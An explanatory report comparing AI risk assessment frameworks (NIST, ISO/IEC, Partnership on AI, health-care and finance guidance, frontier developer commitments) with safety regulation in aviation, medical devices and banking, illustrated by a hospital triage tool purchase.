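# Risk assessment standards for AI in high-stakes uses, compared with safety rules in aviation, medicine and finance

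## What a risk assessment standard is, and how three regulated sectors use one

A risk assessment standard is a written, agreed method for working out what could go wrong with a product or activity, how likely and how bad each failure would be, and whether the risk is acceptable. Aircraft makers, medical device manufacturers and banks have long used such methods, under public authorities that can step in when a product or practice turns out to be unsafe. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI), and organisations that use it in health care, credit, transport and public safety, have more recently begun to write their own. Comparing the AI methods with the older ones requires some shared vocabulary and a rough idea of how products get from design into use in aviation, medicine and finance.

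### Hazard, likelihood, severity and risk

Safety engineers call a potential source of harm a hazard. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety arguments for advanced AI, repeats the engineering definition of risk as the combination of the probability that harm will occur and the severity of that harm. A pond in the garden of a nursery school is a hazard even at night, when the garden is empty. The risk depends on how easily a child could get to the water and how severe the harm would be.

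*Risk management* (2018), better known as ISO 31000, is the general guide to the subject from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a worldwide federation of national standards bodies. It defines likelihood as the chance of something happening, whether measured as a frequency or judged from experience and described in ordinary words.

ISO 31000 defines risk much more broadly than engineers do, as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which can be good or bad. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) contrast this with ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for writers of safety standards, which defines risk as the probability and severity of harm to people. They prefer the narrower definition for the most capable AI models, because the main aim there is to protect life.

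The choice of definition affects which risks a company records. Under the broad definition, a company can enter a late product launch, a fall in revenue and an injured customer in the same register, since each affects one of its objectives. IRMSA's *ISO 31000:2018 Risk Assessment Pack* (2026), a set of templates from the Institute of Risk Management South Africa, contains a sample scale for grading impact. The scale covers financial loss, downtime, damage to reputation and trouble with regulators, but not physical injury. An organisation can add injury, but the broad definition does not require it to.

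### The steps of an assessment

ISO arranges the work in a sequence that any organisation can follow, and the nursery's pond is enough to illustrate it.

The organisation first sets its criteria by deciding what the assessment will cover and how much risk it will accept. The nursery might decide that no child should be able to reach the water without an adult present. It is better to decide this before anyone has priced a fence, because afterwards the school will be tempted to call whatever it can afford acceptable.

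The staff then identify what could go wrong. Ziosi and colleagues break this down into the sources of risk, the events that might follow, the existing controls and the consequences. Imagining risks is not enough, so IRMSA suggests using interviews, records of past incidents and near misses, plausible future scenarios, and a map of each process showing where one person hands over to another. At the nursery, for example, someone remembers that the garden gate is open on delivery days.

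In the analysis step, the assessor puts an estimate on each of these possibilities. Risk managers separate inherent risk, the exposure before any controls, from residual risk, the exposure that remains with the controls working. IRMSA's templates have the assessor grade every control twice, once for its design and once for how it operates, because a well-designed control can still fail in use. The gate's self-closing latch is a good design, but it does nothing on mornings when a driver props the gate open with a crate. ISO's definition of a control includes a note that controls do not always have the effect people intended or assumed.

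In evaluation, the assessor compares the estimated risk with the criteria. The propped gate fails them, so the nursery must address the risk, which ISO calls treatment. It could fill in the pond, fence it separately or move deliveries to the evening. As Ziosi and colleagues point out, treatment in ISO 31000 can also include transferring or accepting a risk, whereas Guide 51 focuses on reducing it. Insurance would transfer the nursery's financial loss without making the child any safer.

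Monitoring follows and continues indefinitely. Someone checks the latch, records each time the gate was open, and reopens the assessment when a younger class arrives. ISO put more weight on this repetition in the 2018 edition because new experience can overturn a decision made at any earlier step. Throughout the process, the people responsible consult those affected and keep a written record. ISO uses "risk assessment" only for identification, analysis and evaluation, which come after the criteria are set and before treatment.

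### From principle to law

People use the word "standard" for documents with very different binding force. *Division of Standards and Conformity Assessment*, a page from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), quotes the formal definition of a standard as a document that experts settle by consensus, that a recognised body approves, and that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. This definition does not require a standard to be compulsory, or even to set criteria that a product could fail.

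A hospital infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a vein at a set rate, can illustrate how these documents differ. "Medical devices should be safe for patients" is a principle, an aim that any manufacturer can endorse without changing anything. A framework adds goals and steps, but no criteria for passing or failing. ISO 31000 is in substance a framework, although ISO publishes it as an International Standard. Its title describes the contents as guidelines, and ISO states that nobody can use it for certification. ISO confirmed the text in 2023 and now lists it for revision.

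A management system standard sets requirements for how an organisation runs its processes. The main one for makers of medical devices is ISO 13485, which covers how the firm controls design and production, among other things. A product standard sets requirements for the product itself. For example, a standard for pumps might require an alarm when the line blocks. Marketing material can blur this difference. A management system certificate is evidence about a firm's procedures, but a firm with orderly procedures can still design a bad pump. Unlike standards, laws are mandatory for the manufacturer.

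A voluntary standard can become binding, however. According to the FDA, manufacturers may choose whether to conform to a consensus standard unless a regulation incorporates it by reference, which makes the standard's text part of the regulation. ISO 13485, which an international committee wrote for voluntary use, became part of US federal law this way on 2 February 2026, when the rule explained in FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* took effect. Federal statute and regulation prevail wherever they conflict with the standard.

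Aviation regulators accept a standard for aircraft software but don't require manufacturers to use it. RTCA and EUROCAE, industry standards bodies in the United States and Europe, jointly produce the standard, known as DO-178C and ED-12C. In *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts it as one way of meeting the law and lets manufacturers propose another. A manufacturer that chooses the FAA's method must follow it in every respect that applies. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency takes the same approach in *AMC 20-115D* (2017), which says that an alternative must provide a level of software safety equivalent to the standard's and have the agency's approval.

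Someone still has to establish that a product or organisation meets the requirements, a process called conformity assessment. It ranges from a supplier's own signed declaration to testing, inspection and certification, so two firms can claim to conform to the same standard after very different amounts of checking.

### When a use is consequential

A use of AI is consequential when an error can seriously affect someone's life, health, liberty, money or opportunities. The same technology can be consequential in one use and not in another. A program that summarises documents is a convenience in a marketing department, but its use becomes consequential when an official relies on the summary to stop a family's benefits. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argued in *Mission critical* (2023) that many risks of AI come from how a particular system works where people apply it, and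 have little to do with the capabilities of the underlying model. Its examples from British government were benefit decisions, risk assessments at the Home Office and facial recognition in policing.

Each of the older sectors has its own way of identifying the uses that need the most care. In aviation, the more severe the consequences of a function failing, the more rigorously the manufacturer must develop its software. The FDA puts a device in its highest class if the device sustains or supports life, is implanted, or presents a potential unreasonable risk of illness or injury.

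In banking, the Federal Reserve and two other US regulators issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* in April 2026. The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that turns data into estimates, such as the chance that a borrower will default. The regulators want the closest oversight for models of high "materiality", which depends on the model's purpose and how much its output affects the bank's business decisions. They add that even a sound model can carry high risk if someone misuses it.

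Materiality largely measures consequences for the bank. A model used to turn down small loans for a few hundred people might be immaterial to a large lender, even if it determines whether each of them can replace a broken car. Applicants are protected mostly by other laws, such as those against discrimination in lending. Anyone who uses the banks' method for AI in welfare or hiring would have to measure consequences for the people being assessed, because they usually bear the errors and are outside the organisation that assesses the risk.

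### Three routes from design to use

Approval of an aircraft's design covers its components, so the regulator ordinarily assesses a new flight-control system together with the aircraft. FAA's *How it Works* (2026) describes the US process. The manufacturer presents the project and applies for a type certificate, the official approval of a design. The FAA then sets the certification basis, the rules this aircraft must meet, and can add special conditions for unusual features. The manufacturer proposes how it will show compliance with each rule and carries out the analyses, ground tests and flight tests, while the FAA inspects prototypes and checks the findings. A separate production certificate covers the factory. EASA's *Aircraft certification* describes the same division of labour in Europe, where the applicant demonstrates compliance and the agency examines the demonstration in more or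 less depth depending on the risk. Public authorities write the rules, industry bodies write many of the technical standards that support them, and the manufacturer applies both. The authority can stop a product by withholding the certificate, and it can also act on aircraft already in service. Under the US rules in eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives*, the FAA issues a legally enforceable directive when it finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist or develop in other products of the same design. An operator who ignores the directive breaks the law on every flight.

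The FDA sorts medical devices into classes by risk, and the class largely decides how much the manufacturer has to show before the first sale, according to the agency's *How to Study and Market Your Device*. Most of the lowest-risk devices need no review beforehand. For many moderate-risk devices, the manufacturer must file a premarket notification, known as a 510(k), showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. A device with no such predecessor can take a separate route if its risk is low to moderate. Devices in the highest class need premarket approval, which requires scientific evidence that the device itself is safe and effective. Standards bodies such as ISO write the technical standards, the FDA decides which to recognise, and the manufacturer applies them and may declare conformity. The FDA can refuse to let a device onto the market. According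 to FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process*, it can also move a whole type of device into the strictest class when new safety information emerges, and in a recall it reviews the company's plan and monitors the recall through to the end.

The regulators' guidance sets no comparable gate for a bank model. Developers start by stating what the model is for, and they test whether it performs as intended. People with relevant expertise then validate it, generally before first use, by examining its assumptions, data and results and comparing its estimates with what actually happened. The regulators call the underlying attitude "effective challenge", meaning criticism from objective experts who are independent enough to be frank and have enough standing to get the model changed. The bank then monitors the model's performance and repairs or replaces it if it drifts. The regulators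 write the principles, but each bank writes its own policies and thresholds, applies them to itself, and normally decides when to stop a model. The Federal Reserve and the other regulators state that failing to follow the guidance will not in itself bring supervisory criticism, though they may act where poor control of models leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practice. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's bulletin announcing the guidance to national banks, adds that the guidance does not cover generative AI.

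### Four questions for the comparison

The regulated sectors therefore do not share a single approach that AI standards could copy. An aircraft maker needs a public authority's permission before its product enters service, while a bank mostly needs only its own internal approval. Four questions bring out such differences, and they apply equally well to the documents that AI companies and partnership bodies have produced.

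Sectors differ in who decides how much risk is acceptable. An aviation authority settles the rules for a design before the main tests begin, while a bank sets its own limits for a model's performance.

A maker can sometimes submit evidence that its device resembles an older one. If there is no earlier product to compare it with, the maker has to show that the device is safe in its own right, which is harder.

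A colleague of the developer, a paid outsider or a public official may check the assessment, and it matters a good deal whether that person can require a change.

A risk assessment made before release is a forecast. After release, the software may change, the conditions of use may shift, or somebody may get hurt. Whether anyone compares the forecast with what happened depends on who has to monitor the product, whom they must notify, and who can take it out of use.

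## Standards for organisations that deploy AI

Most hospitals, banks and public agencies that use AI buy it from someone else. These organisations, called deployers, seldom know in detail how the developer trained or tested the system. Several bodies have written documents to help deployers assess the risks, and an example purchase can show what each document adds. Suppose a group of eight hospitals wants to buy a triage tool for its emergency departments. The tool takes a patient's age, symptoms and vital signs at the front desk and suggests how soon a doctor should see them. A nurse makes the final decision. If the tool ranks someone with a serious infection too low and the nurse agrees, that patient could wait for hours.

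### NIST's four functions

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency for measurement and standards, wrote the general framework that many of the other texts build on. NIST released it on 26 January 2023 after public workshops and several drafts, according to its overview page, *AI Risk Management Framework*. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) describes the framework as voluntary and independent of any sector or use, so a hospital and a shipping company can work from the same text. It divides risk management into four functions, called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Each function consists of short statements of what an organisation should have in place, which *AI RMF Core* (2023) lists in full.

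Govern concerns the organisation as a whole. The hospital group would keep an inventory of its AI systems, record who is responsible for each, and make senior executives responsible for decisions about risk. It would also plan how to retire a system safely. Because an outside supplier provides the triage tool, the group needs a contingency plan in case the supplier's service fails. This could be as simple as returning to the paper form that nurses used before.

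Under Map, the group records what the tool is for, where it will be used, who will use it, what its known limits are and how people will oversee it. For example, the group might note that the tool covers adults who walk in, but not children or patients who arrive by ambulance, and that a nurse can override any suggestion. The group then estimates the likelihood and size of each possible effect, good or bad, using past experience with similar systems, public incident reports and the views of outsiders. NIST expects this to be enough for a first decision on whether to go ahead. A hospital that mostly treats children could decide against the tool at this point and avoid paying for a trial.

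Measure is the testing stage. NIST wants organisations to test a system before deployment and regularly afterwards, under conditions similar to those of actual use. Good results from a large university hospital would be weak evidence of how well the tool works in a small rural department at night. Independent assessors, or internal experts who did not help develop the system, should take part. The group should also record any risk that it cannot or will not measure. This step is easy to skip, but it matters for triage because the hospitals can count the patients whom the tool ranked too low, but may have no way to count how often a tired nurse accepted a suggestion that they would have questioned earlier in the shift.

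In the Manage function, the group acts on the results. It decides whether the tool does its job and whether deployment should proceed, deals with the most serious risks first, and documents the risk that remains. Someone must have the means and the authority to switch the tool off. The group also needs a plan for monitoring the tool, handling incidents and letting people challenge the tool's results.

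NIST states that these actions are not a checklist. An organisation may choose among them, and once it has Govern in place it may carry out the other functions in any order. A small clinic that could never complete every action can therefore still use the framework. But an organisation's statement that it "uses the NIST framework" is weak evidence of what it has done. A hospital that says this may have tested its tool on thousands of old records, or it may only have written an inventory and a policy.

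### Profiles and a renamed successor

NIST publishes supplements called profiles, which adapt the framework to particular technologies and settings. The main one, from July 2024, covers generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. It describes twelve risks that these systems create or make worse, and suggests actions against them. One is confabulation, in which a system confidently states something false. The profile would be relevant to the hospital group if the triage tool also summarised the patient's complaint for the doctor, because the summary could include a symptom that the patient never mentioned.

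A profile for operators of critical infrastructure is at an earlier stage. NIST released a concept note for it in April 2026.

For computer security, NIST's *Cyber AI Profile* follows the outcomes of a different document, the agency's Cybersecurity Framework, which has its own set of functions. Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* reports that the agency published the preliminary draft on 16 December 2025 with three focus areas: Secure, Detect and Thwart. Broadly, these cover protecting AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. A hospital that wants to follow NIST on both safety and security therefore has to map one tool onto two frameworks.

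The main framework, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, is also changing. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. This affects substance as well as wording, because the outcomes listed in the 2023 text include involving a diverse team in decisions about risk and assessing the environmental impact of training models.

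On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of the successor, SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. SI stands for "Super Intelligence", the term US federal documents have used in place of "artificial intelligence" since an executive order of autumn 2026. The term does not imply any particular level of ability and also covers a modest triage tool. NIST illustrates the draft with the same four functions, so organisations that have arranged their work around them can probably keep that arrangement.

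### How three ISO standards divide the work

ISO publishes its AI standards jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), and three of them matter most to a deployer. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) is a management system standard, and outside bodies can certify organisations against it. The other two contain only guidance. ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) explains how to manage risks from AI, and ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) explains how to assess the effects of an AI system on people and society.

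To conform to ISO/IEC 42001, the hospital group would first define the scope of its management system, which might cover all eight hospitals or only their emergency departments. Its top managers would adopt an AI policy and set objectives. The group would then need a risk assessment method that gives consistent and comparable results when repeated. The method would need revision if one assessor rated a triage tool's risk as trivial and another rated the same risk as grave.

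The group next chooses its controls and checks them against a list of 38 in an annex, including controls on data quality, information for users and dealings with suppliers. It may leave out a control but must explain why in a document called a statement of applicability. A hospital that buys its AI tools could reasonably leave out some controls on system design, since the vendor does that work. Managers must approve the plan for treating the risks and accept any remaining risk. The group then holds internal audits and management reviews at planned intervals.

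ISO/IEC 42001 requires a risk assessment but gives little guidance on how to do one well, and ISO/IEC 23894 helps to fill that gap. It follows the structure of ISO 31000 and adds guidance specific to AI. Its annexes list common objectives, such as fairness and robustness, and common sources of risk, such as the degree of automation and problems with machine learning data. For the triage tool, an assessor using the list of risk sources would check how much judgement the nurse still exercises and whether the patients in the training data resemble current patients.

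In everyday use, businesses apply the term "impact assessment" more loosely than ISO, which uses it for the consequences to individuals, groups and societies. *AI Governance Behind the Scenes* (2024), a report from the US policy organisation Future of Privacy Forum, describes AI impact assessments as evaluations that organisations perform to identify and address potential risks from AI models and systems, a definition that would include risks to the organisation's own revenue.

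The narrower meaning of risk is important because ISO 31000's broad definition does not place injury to a patient above a late launch. ISO/IEC 42001 compensates for this by requiring organisations to assess the consequences for people separately and consider the results in their risk assessment.

Following ISO/IEC 42005, the hospital group would describe the tool, its data and where staff will use it, and identify everyone it could affect. It would list benefits and harms, including harms from failure and reasonably foreseeable misuse. For example, staff might use the urgency score to decide who can go home, although the vendor designed it only to order the queue. Patients who speak little English might describe their symptoms in fewer words, and the tool might classify a short description as a mild complaint. ISO also advises organisations to decide in advance which uses are sensitive enough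 to need closer scrutiny, and when to repeat the assessment.

### The Partnership on AI's company-level drafts

A hospital group that followed NIST and ISO for every AI tool would have a separate assessment for each one, but its board would still not know how the risks add up across the group. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, civil society groups and academics, has written two drafts that address risk across a whole organisation.

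They grew out of a survey of corporate reports. According to Partnership on AI's *Enterprise AI*, the page for its work with businesses, the survey covered 50 of the world's largest companies and found significant gaps in what they disclosed. The survey itself, Partnership on AI's *Disclosure of AI-related impacts, risks, and opportunities* (2025), found that risks arising from AI vendors were among the most neglected topics, with coverage of no more than 28% in any category it compared. A hospital takes on these risks when it buys a tool, so their omission is a problem. The survey recommended creating a framework for companies to assess AI at the corporate level.

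Partnership on AI published its draft Corporate AI Risk Assessment Framework in May 2026. *Moving from Theory to Action in AI Risk Management*, the article that introduced it, explains that companies already have formal frameworks from NIST, ISO and others but still struggle to turn them into something precise and practical. The draft therefore identifies the issues, topics and activities that a company should look at. It does not prescribe a process for managing them, so a company can use NIST's or ISO's. The topics include transparency, effects on workers, and synthetic media (AI-generated content such as images or audio).

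The draft is intended for boards, senior executives and people in corporate roles such as strategy, compliance and investor relations. Investors can also use it to work out what to ask a company. The assessment covers the company's own operations and its whole value chain, from suppliers to customers. For the hospital group, it would cover all the AI that the group uses or depends on, rather than one triage tool. The board might discover that three departments rely on the same vendor, or that nobody has reviewed the software for screening job applicants because nobody thought of it as clinical. Even an excellent conventional assessment of the triage tool could miss both problems.

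The steering committee for the Partnership's business programme includes staff from Google, Microsoft, Salesforce and Adobe, alongside members from groups such as the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Institute for the Future of Work. Some of these companies sell AI to the organisations that would use the framework. They know the products well, but they also have an interest in how demanding its questions about vendors are. Partnership on AI was still inviting comments on the draft in late 2026.

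The second draft helps companies with external reporting, while the risk framework describes good governance and management inside the company, according to Partnership on AI's *Investors Need Better Information About How Companies are Using AI*. In *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), published in July, Partnership on AI says it wants companies to add AI to the financial and sustainability reports they already produce, and that it is not creating a new reporting standard. None of the main sustainability reporting standards has a topic devoted to AI, but all of them allow companies to report on it.

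The recommendations have four parts:

- Governance covers how the board oversees AI and which managers answer for it, including whether the board signs off the results of the AI risk assessment.
- Strategy covers the effects of AI on the business and on people, society and the environment.
- The part on managing impacts, risks and opportunities covers how the company finds them, ranks them and responds, and what remedy it offers to people who suffer harm.
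- Metrics and targets cover how the company tracks its own performance.

Under strategy, Partnership on AI asks whether the company or its customers use AI in high-risk applications, and what share of revenue comes from those applications. Its examples include critical infrastructure, employment decisions, law enforcement, access to essential services, and mental health advice, with a final catch-all for other uses that pose elevated risks to safety or rights. Hospital triage would fit under essential services or the catch-all, though it is not named.

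A company can rank harms by how many people they affect, how severe they are, and whether they are reversible. Reversibility distinguishes errors that might otherwise look alike in a risk register. A hospital can refund thousands of patients overcharged by its billing software, but it may be unable to undo the harm to one patient whose treatment was delayed by its triage tool.

Materiality determines what the group reports. Information is financially material if leaving it out could reasonably be expected to influence investors or lenders. Some reporting standards use effects on people and the environment as the test instead, or as a second test. A triage tool at one small hospital would probably not be financially material, even if it had harmed several patients. Whether the public hears about the harm could then depend on which reporting standard the group follows.

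### Texts from health care and finance

A general framework has to leave the clinical details to its users. Two American health organisations, the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI, have tried to supply some of them. *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* (Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen, 2026) describes the Joint Commission as the country's primary hospital accreditor. The Coalition for Health AI is a non-profit founded by clinicians. The Joint Commission (2025) announced their partnership in June 2025, and the Coalition for Health AI (2025) announced the first result, a guidance document, on 17 September.

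*The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, by the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI, sets out seven elements: policies and governance, patient privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, voluntary reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and training. It covers how hospitals should deploy and use AI, including tools for scheduling and billing as well as clinical ones. The two bodies say they do not intend it to direct the development of tools or to validate how well any tool works.

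The most practical advice for the hospital group is to ask the vendor, before signing, how it tested and validated the tool for its intended use, how it evaluated relevant biases, and whether it will tune or validate the tool on a representative sample of the group's own patients. The two sides should also agree during contract negotiations who will monitor the tool after the purchase. If the vendor refuses to test on local patients, the group would have to do that testing itself or buy the tool without it, though a refusal doesn't necessarily mean the product is bad.

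The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI base the level of monitoring on how closely a tool is tied to decisions about patients and what could go wrong if it performed badly. An organisation should therefore check a triage tool much more often than a program that drafts appointment letters. It should keep its governing body informed and, where appropriate, tell patients when AI directly affects their care. If something goes wrong, staff should record it as they would any other patient safety event, and the organisation should report it confidentially to an independent body that can share the lessons. The Joint Commission and the Coalition chose voluntary reporting partly because they feared that regulatory burden would stifle innovation.

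They called this first version high-level and promised to follow it with detailed playbooks containing recommended baseline controls, and then a voluntary certification programme based on the playbooks.

The Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework adapts NIST's framework to finance. The Cyber Risk Institute, a non-profit organisation of financial firms, developed it, and the US Treasury released it in February 2026. The controls a firm should have under the framework depend on how far it has adopted AI, so a small bank with one chatbot has less to do than a large lender that uses AI throughout its business. Its release was timely because the model risk guidance that US banking regulators issued two months later does not cover generative AI.

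RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance website, argues that the finance framework, NIST's framework, the regulators' model guidance and the European Union's AI Act differ in terminology but call for nearly identical documents from a firm. This is plausible for basic paperwork, since an inventory, a named owner and a test report will serve under almost any of these texts. It is less convincing for the judgements behind that paperwork. The regulators' guidance bases a model's importance largely on its effect on the bank, whereas an ISO-style impact assessment starts with the loan applicant.

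### Who sets the pass mark

Suppose the hospital group has followed all of this advice and tests the triage tool on the old records of 1,000 patients who turned out to need urgent treatment. The tool would have ranked 60 of them too low, while the nurses who saw them ranked 80 too low, so the tool appears to do better overall. But among the 100 patients who needed an interpreter, the tool would have ranked 15 too low, compared with 10 for the nurses.

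Should the group buy it? Each document gives the managers somewhere to record these figures, but no number to compare them with.

| Document | What the group would record after the trial | What it would compare the result with |
|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | Test conditions, error rates for both groups of patients, risks that the trial could not measure | Its own risk tolerance |
| ISO/IEC 42001, with 23894 | Level of risk, chosen controls, managers' acceptance of the remaining risk | Its own risk criteria |
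| ISO/IEC 42005 | Harm to patients who need an interpreter, and measures to reduce it | Its own thresholds and impact scales |
| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI guidance | Vendor's answers on validation and bias, the person responsible for monitoring, the schedule of checks | No stated limit on errors |
| Partnership on AI disclosure draft | Any material effects on patients or on the group's finances | Its own metrics and targets |

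The NIST framework comes closest to setting a test that a system could fail. One of its outcomes is that the organisation has shown the system to be safe, with a remaining risk no higher than the organisation's risk tolerance. But another outcome leaves the organisation to set that tolerance, so two groups could follow the framework and reach different decisions about the same tool. A group that accepted 70 errors per 1,000 urgent patients could approve it, while a group that refused to accept any increase in errors for patients with interpreters would have to reject it or restrict its use.

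NIST and ISO have good reason not to set an acceptable error rate, because they write for every sector and no single rate would make sense for both a triage tool and a spam filter. The Partnership on AI adds that metrics for the effects of AI are at an early stage and that many of those effects are not suited to numerical measurement at all. These reasons are weaker for a document that covers only hospitals. The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI could in principle set a minimum standard for triage, such as requiring that no group of patients fare worse than under the nurses' own judgement. Agreeing on even that would take clinical evidence and much debate, and their initial guidance, which covered everything from billing to diagnosis, was probably not the place for it.

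If the limit is left open, hospitals will set it under pressure. By the time the trial results arrive, a hospital group may have spent months on the purchase and announced shorter waiting times. NIST lists risk tolerance under Map, before any testing, but it lets organisations take the steps in any order, so a group can still set its limit at 70 after seeing a trial result of 60.

### Problems that one deployer cannot solve

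These documents are most useful on matters that the deployer knows best. The hospital group knows its patients, its staffing at night and how its staff use software, which a developer in another city doesn't, and many failures come from these local conditions. An organisation that worked seriously through NIST's Map function or an ISO impact assessment would understand what it was buying much better than one that relied on the vendor's brochure.

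The group has much less power over anything the developer controls. It can ask how the vendor tested the tool, but a voluntary document for hospitals does not oblige the vendor to answer. A large hospital chain may be able to insist on good answers in the contract. A rural hospital with one emergency department has less bargaining power, and probably nobody on its staff who could check the answers.

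Responsibility after a failure is also unsettled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports on a May 2026 meeting of more than 400 people from government, industry and universities. The agency's list of remaining tasks includes clarifying how developers, deployers and users should coordinate during an incident and who is responsible for what. Palmieri and colleagues find it similarly unclear in American medicine who should set the rules, who should validate the models and who should pay when things go wrong. If a patient dies after the tool ranked them low, the hospital may blame the vendor's model, the vendor may blame the hospital's data, and both may blame the nurse who made the final decision.

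Finally, each deployer assesses only its own use. Fifty hospitals might buy the same triage tool, and each might see one or two strange rankings a year among patients with a rare condition. That would look like bad luck to any one hospital. Someone who could see all fifty sets of records might notice a fault in the tool, but reporting such cases is voluntary under the health guidance.

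## Standards and commitments among developers of the most capable models

Many vendors of AI products, such as triage tools, adapt a general-purpose model built by another company. Such a model can do many tasks and has no single stated use. A fault in it can affect a hospital, a bank and a benefits office at the same time, and none of them can correct it. Only a few companies train the most capable of these models, called frontier models. Since 2023 these companies have tried to agree on how to assess the risks, partly because each fears falling behind if it alone is careful.

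### Matching the precautions to the release

In October 2023, the Partnership on AI released *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* for public comment. The Partnership uses "foundation model" to mean a general-purpose model that others can build on. The guidance has 22 guidelines, from looking for new risks during development to disclosing severe effects on jobs. How many apply depends on how capable the model is and how its developer releases it.

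Partnership on AI sorts models into three types. Specialised models do a narrow task with little potential for harm, such as generating music. Advanced models include chatbots, image generators and some scientific models. Frontier models go well beyond the current state of the art. A small model that only imitates voices can still count as advanced, because a fraudster could use it to impersonate someone's daughter on the telephone.

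There are four types of release. With open access, anyone can download the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves. With restricted access, the developer keeps the weights, and customers use the model through a website or programming interface. Closed development limits access to staff and a few outside testers. A research release demonstrates an idea without supplying a finished product. Three types of model and four types of release make twelve combinations, each with its own list of guidelines.

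The Partnership on AI published a checklist for frontier models under restricted access in late 2024, *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*. All 22 guidelines apply to these models, and the checklist separates baseline practices, the suggested minimum, from recommended practices that go further. Under the checklist, before training the full model, the developer forecasts its capabilities and writes a "pre-systems card" describing the planned training data, tests and safety evaluations. The developer also trains and tests a smaller version first, then uses the results to correct the forecast.

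Before release, staff and outsiders evaluate the model, and the outsiders should have enough access, computing power and time to do it properly. Some of them attack the model to find out how people could misuse it, a practice called red teaming. The developer sets terms of use, checks who its customers are and limits how many requests they can make. After release, it monitors the model, notifies regulators and partners of critical incidents, and keeps written criteria for restricting, suspending or retiring the model.

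Much of this depends on the developer keeping control of the model. If a triage software vendor uses a frontier model through the developer's interface, the developer can fix a fault for every hospital overnight. It can also withdraw the model, which would return nurses to paper forms.

A developer that has released the weights can do neither. Partnership on AI therefore divides the safety work for an advanced open-access model among the original developer, the companies that adapt the model, the websites that host it and the businesses that build applications with it. The developer filters the training data and tests the model before release. Those tests can include retraining the model to behave as badly as possible, because someone else may well try that later. The hosting website handles complaints about the models it offers. The triage vendor would add safeguards suited to medicine and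 keep testing its adapted version.

The Partnership acknowledges that some of these measures are weak. A licence can forbid harmful uses, but usually only the rights holder can enforce it, and a strict licence may drive users to models with fewer safeguards. When the Partnership wrote the checklist, there were no robust watermarks (hidden marks that identify AI output) for text. Even with a better watermark, users of an open model could run it without one.

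Both checklists give developers much more guidance on what to do than on when to stop. The Partnership wants frontier developers to define the circumstances in which they should not release a model, but leaves the definition to them. It also advises restricting access to frontier models until the developer has demonstrated adequate safeguards, but gives no test of adequacy. The nearest equivalent to an aircraft maker's demonstration of compliance is a written "safety case" explaining why the model is safe enough to develop. This is a recommended practice, so a developer can meet the suggested minimum without it.

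### The Frontier Model Forum

The Partnership on AI's checklist refers developers to the Frontier Model Forum for help with evaluations. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum, a non-profit funded by its member companies, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Unlike the Partnership, the Forum admits only companies that develop frontier models.

The Forum's mandate is to identify good safety practice, support the development of standards, advance safety research, and help companies, governments and researchers share information. In its first year, the Forum and several philanthropic donors set up a fund of more than $10 million for independent safety research. Its members have since signed an agreement to exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities.

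In 2025 the Forum began a series of technical reports on how to implement a frontier safety framework, which is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Each of the early reports covers one part of this work, such as assessing capabilities, setting thresholds, choosing safeguards or using outside assessors, across all the main risks. In February 2026 the Forum published a report on cyber risk, the first in the series to cover a single risk domain. This change makes sense because general advice on testing is of limited use when the possible tests differ so much between domains. A tester can build a simulated company network and let a model try to break in, but nobody can responsibly run the equivalent test for a biological weapon.

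These reports describe practice and offer recommendations, but they don't set requirements, and no one certifies developers against them. They are still useful because the members have run tests on unreleased models that few outsiders have seen, and a newer developer could save months by reading how they did it. But because each report has to be acceptable to six competitors, it is likely to stay close to what all six already accept. If one member tested its models much less thoroughly than the others, it would be awkward to point that out in a report based on shared practice.

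An industry document can still gain regulatory force, as RTCA's aircraft software standard did once the FAA accepted it. A regulator could treat the Forum's reports the same way, but someone would first have to rewrite them as requirements that a developer could fail to meet.

### The Seoul commitments and the frameworks

Governments obtained more specific promises from developers in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies had signed. The signatories included the four founders of the Forum and companies outside it, such as xAI, Mistral AI in France, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu AI in China. Four more companies signed later.

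The signatories promised to assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. Each company would set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, explain how it would keep the risk below them, and say what it would do if a model reached one. Each also committed not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold. They also promised internal accountability and openness to outsiders, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. They were to publish safety frameworks covering all of this by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

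The commitment not to deploy is as strong as any an aviation authority could require, but the company chooses the threshold, runs the test and decides whether its safeguards are adequate. The text mentions input from home governments on thresholds, "as appropriate", but gives them no veto. An aircraft maker also runs most of its own tests, but it must meet rules that the FAA set beforehand.

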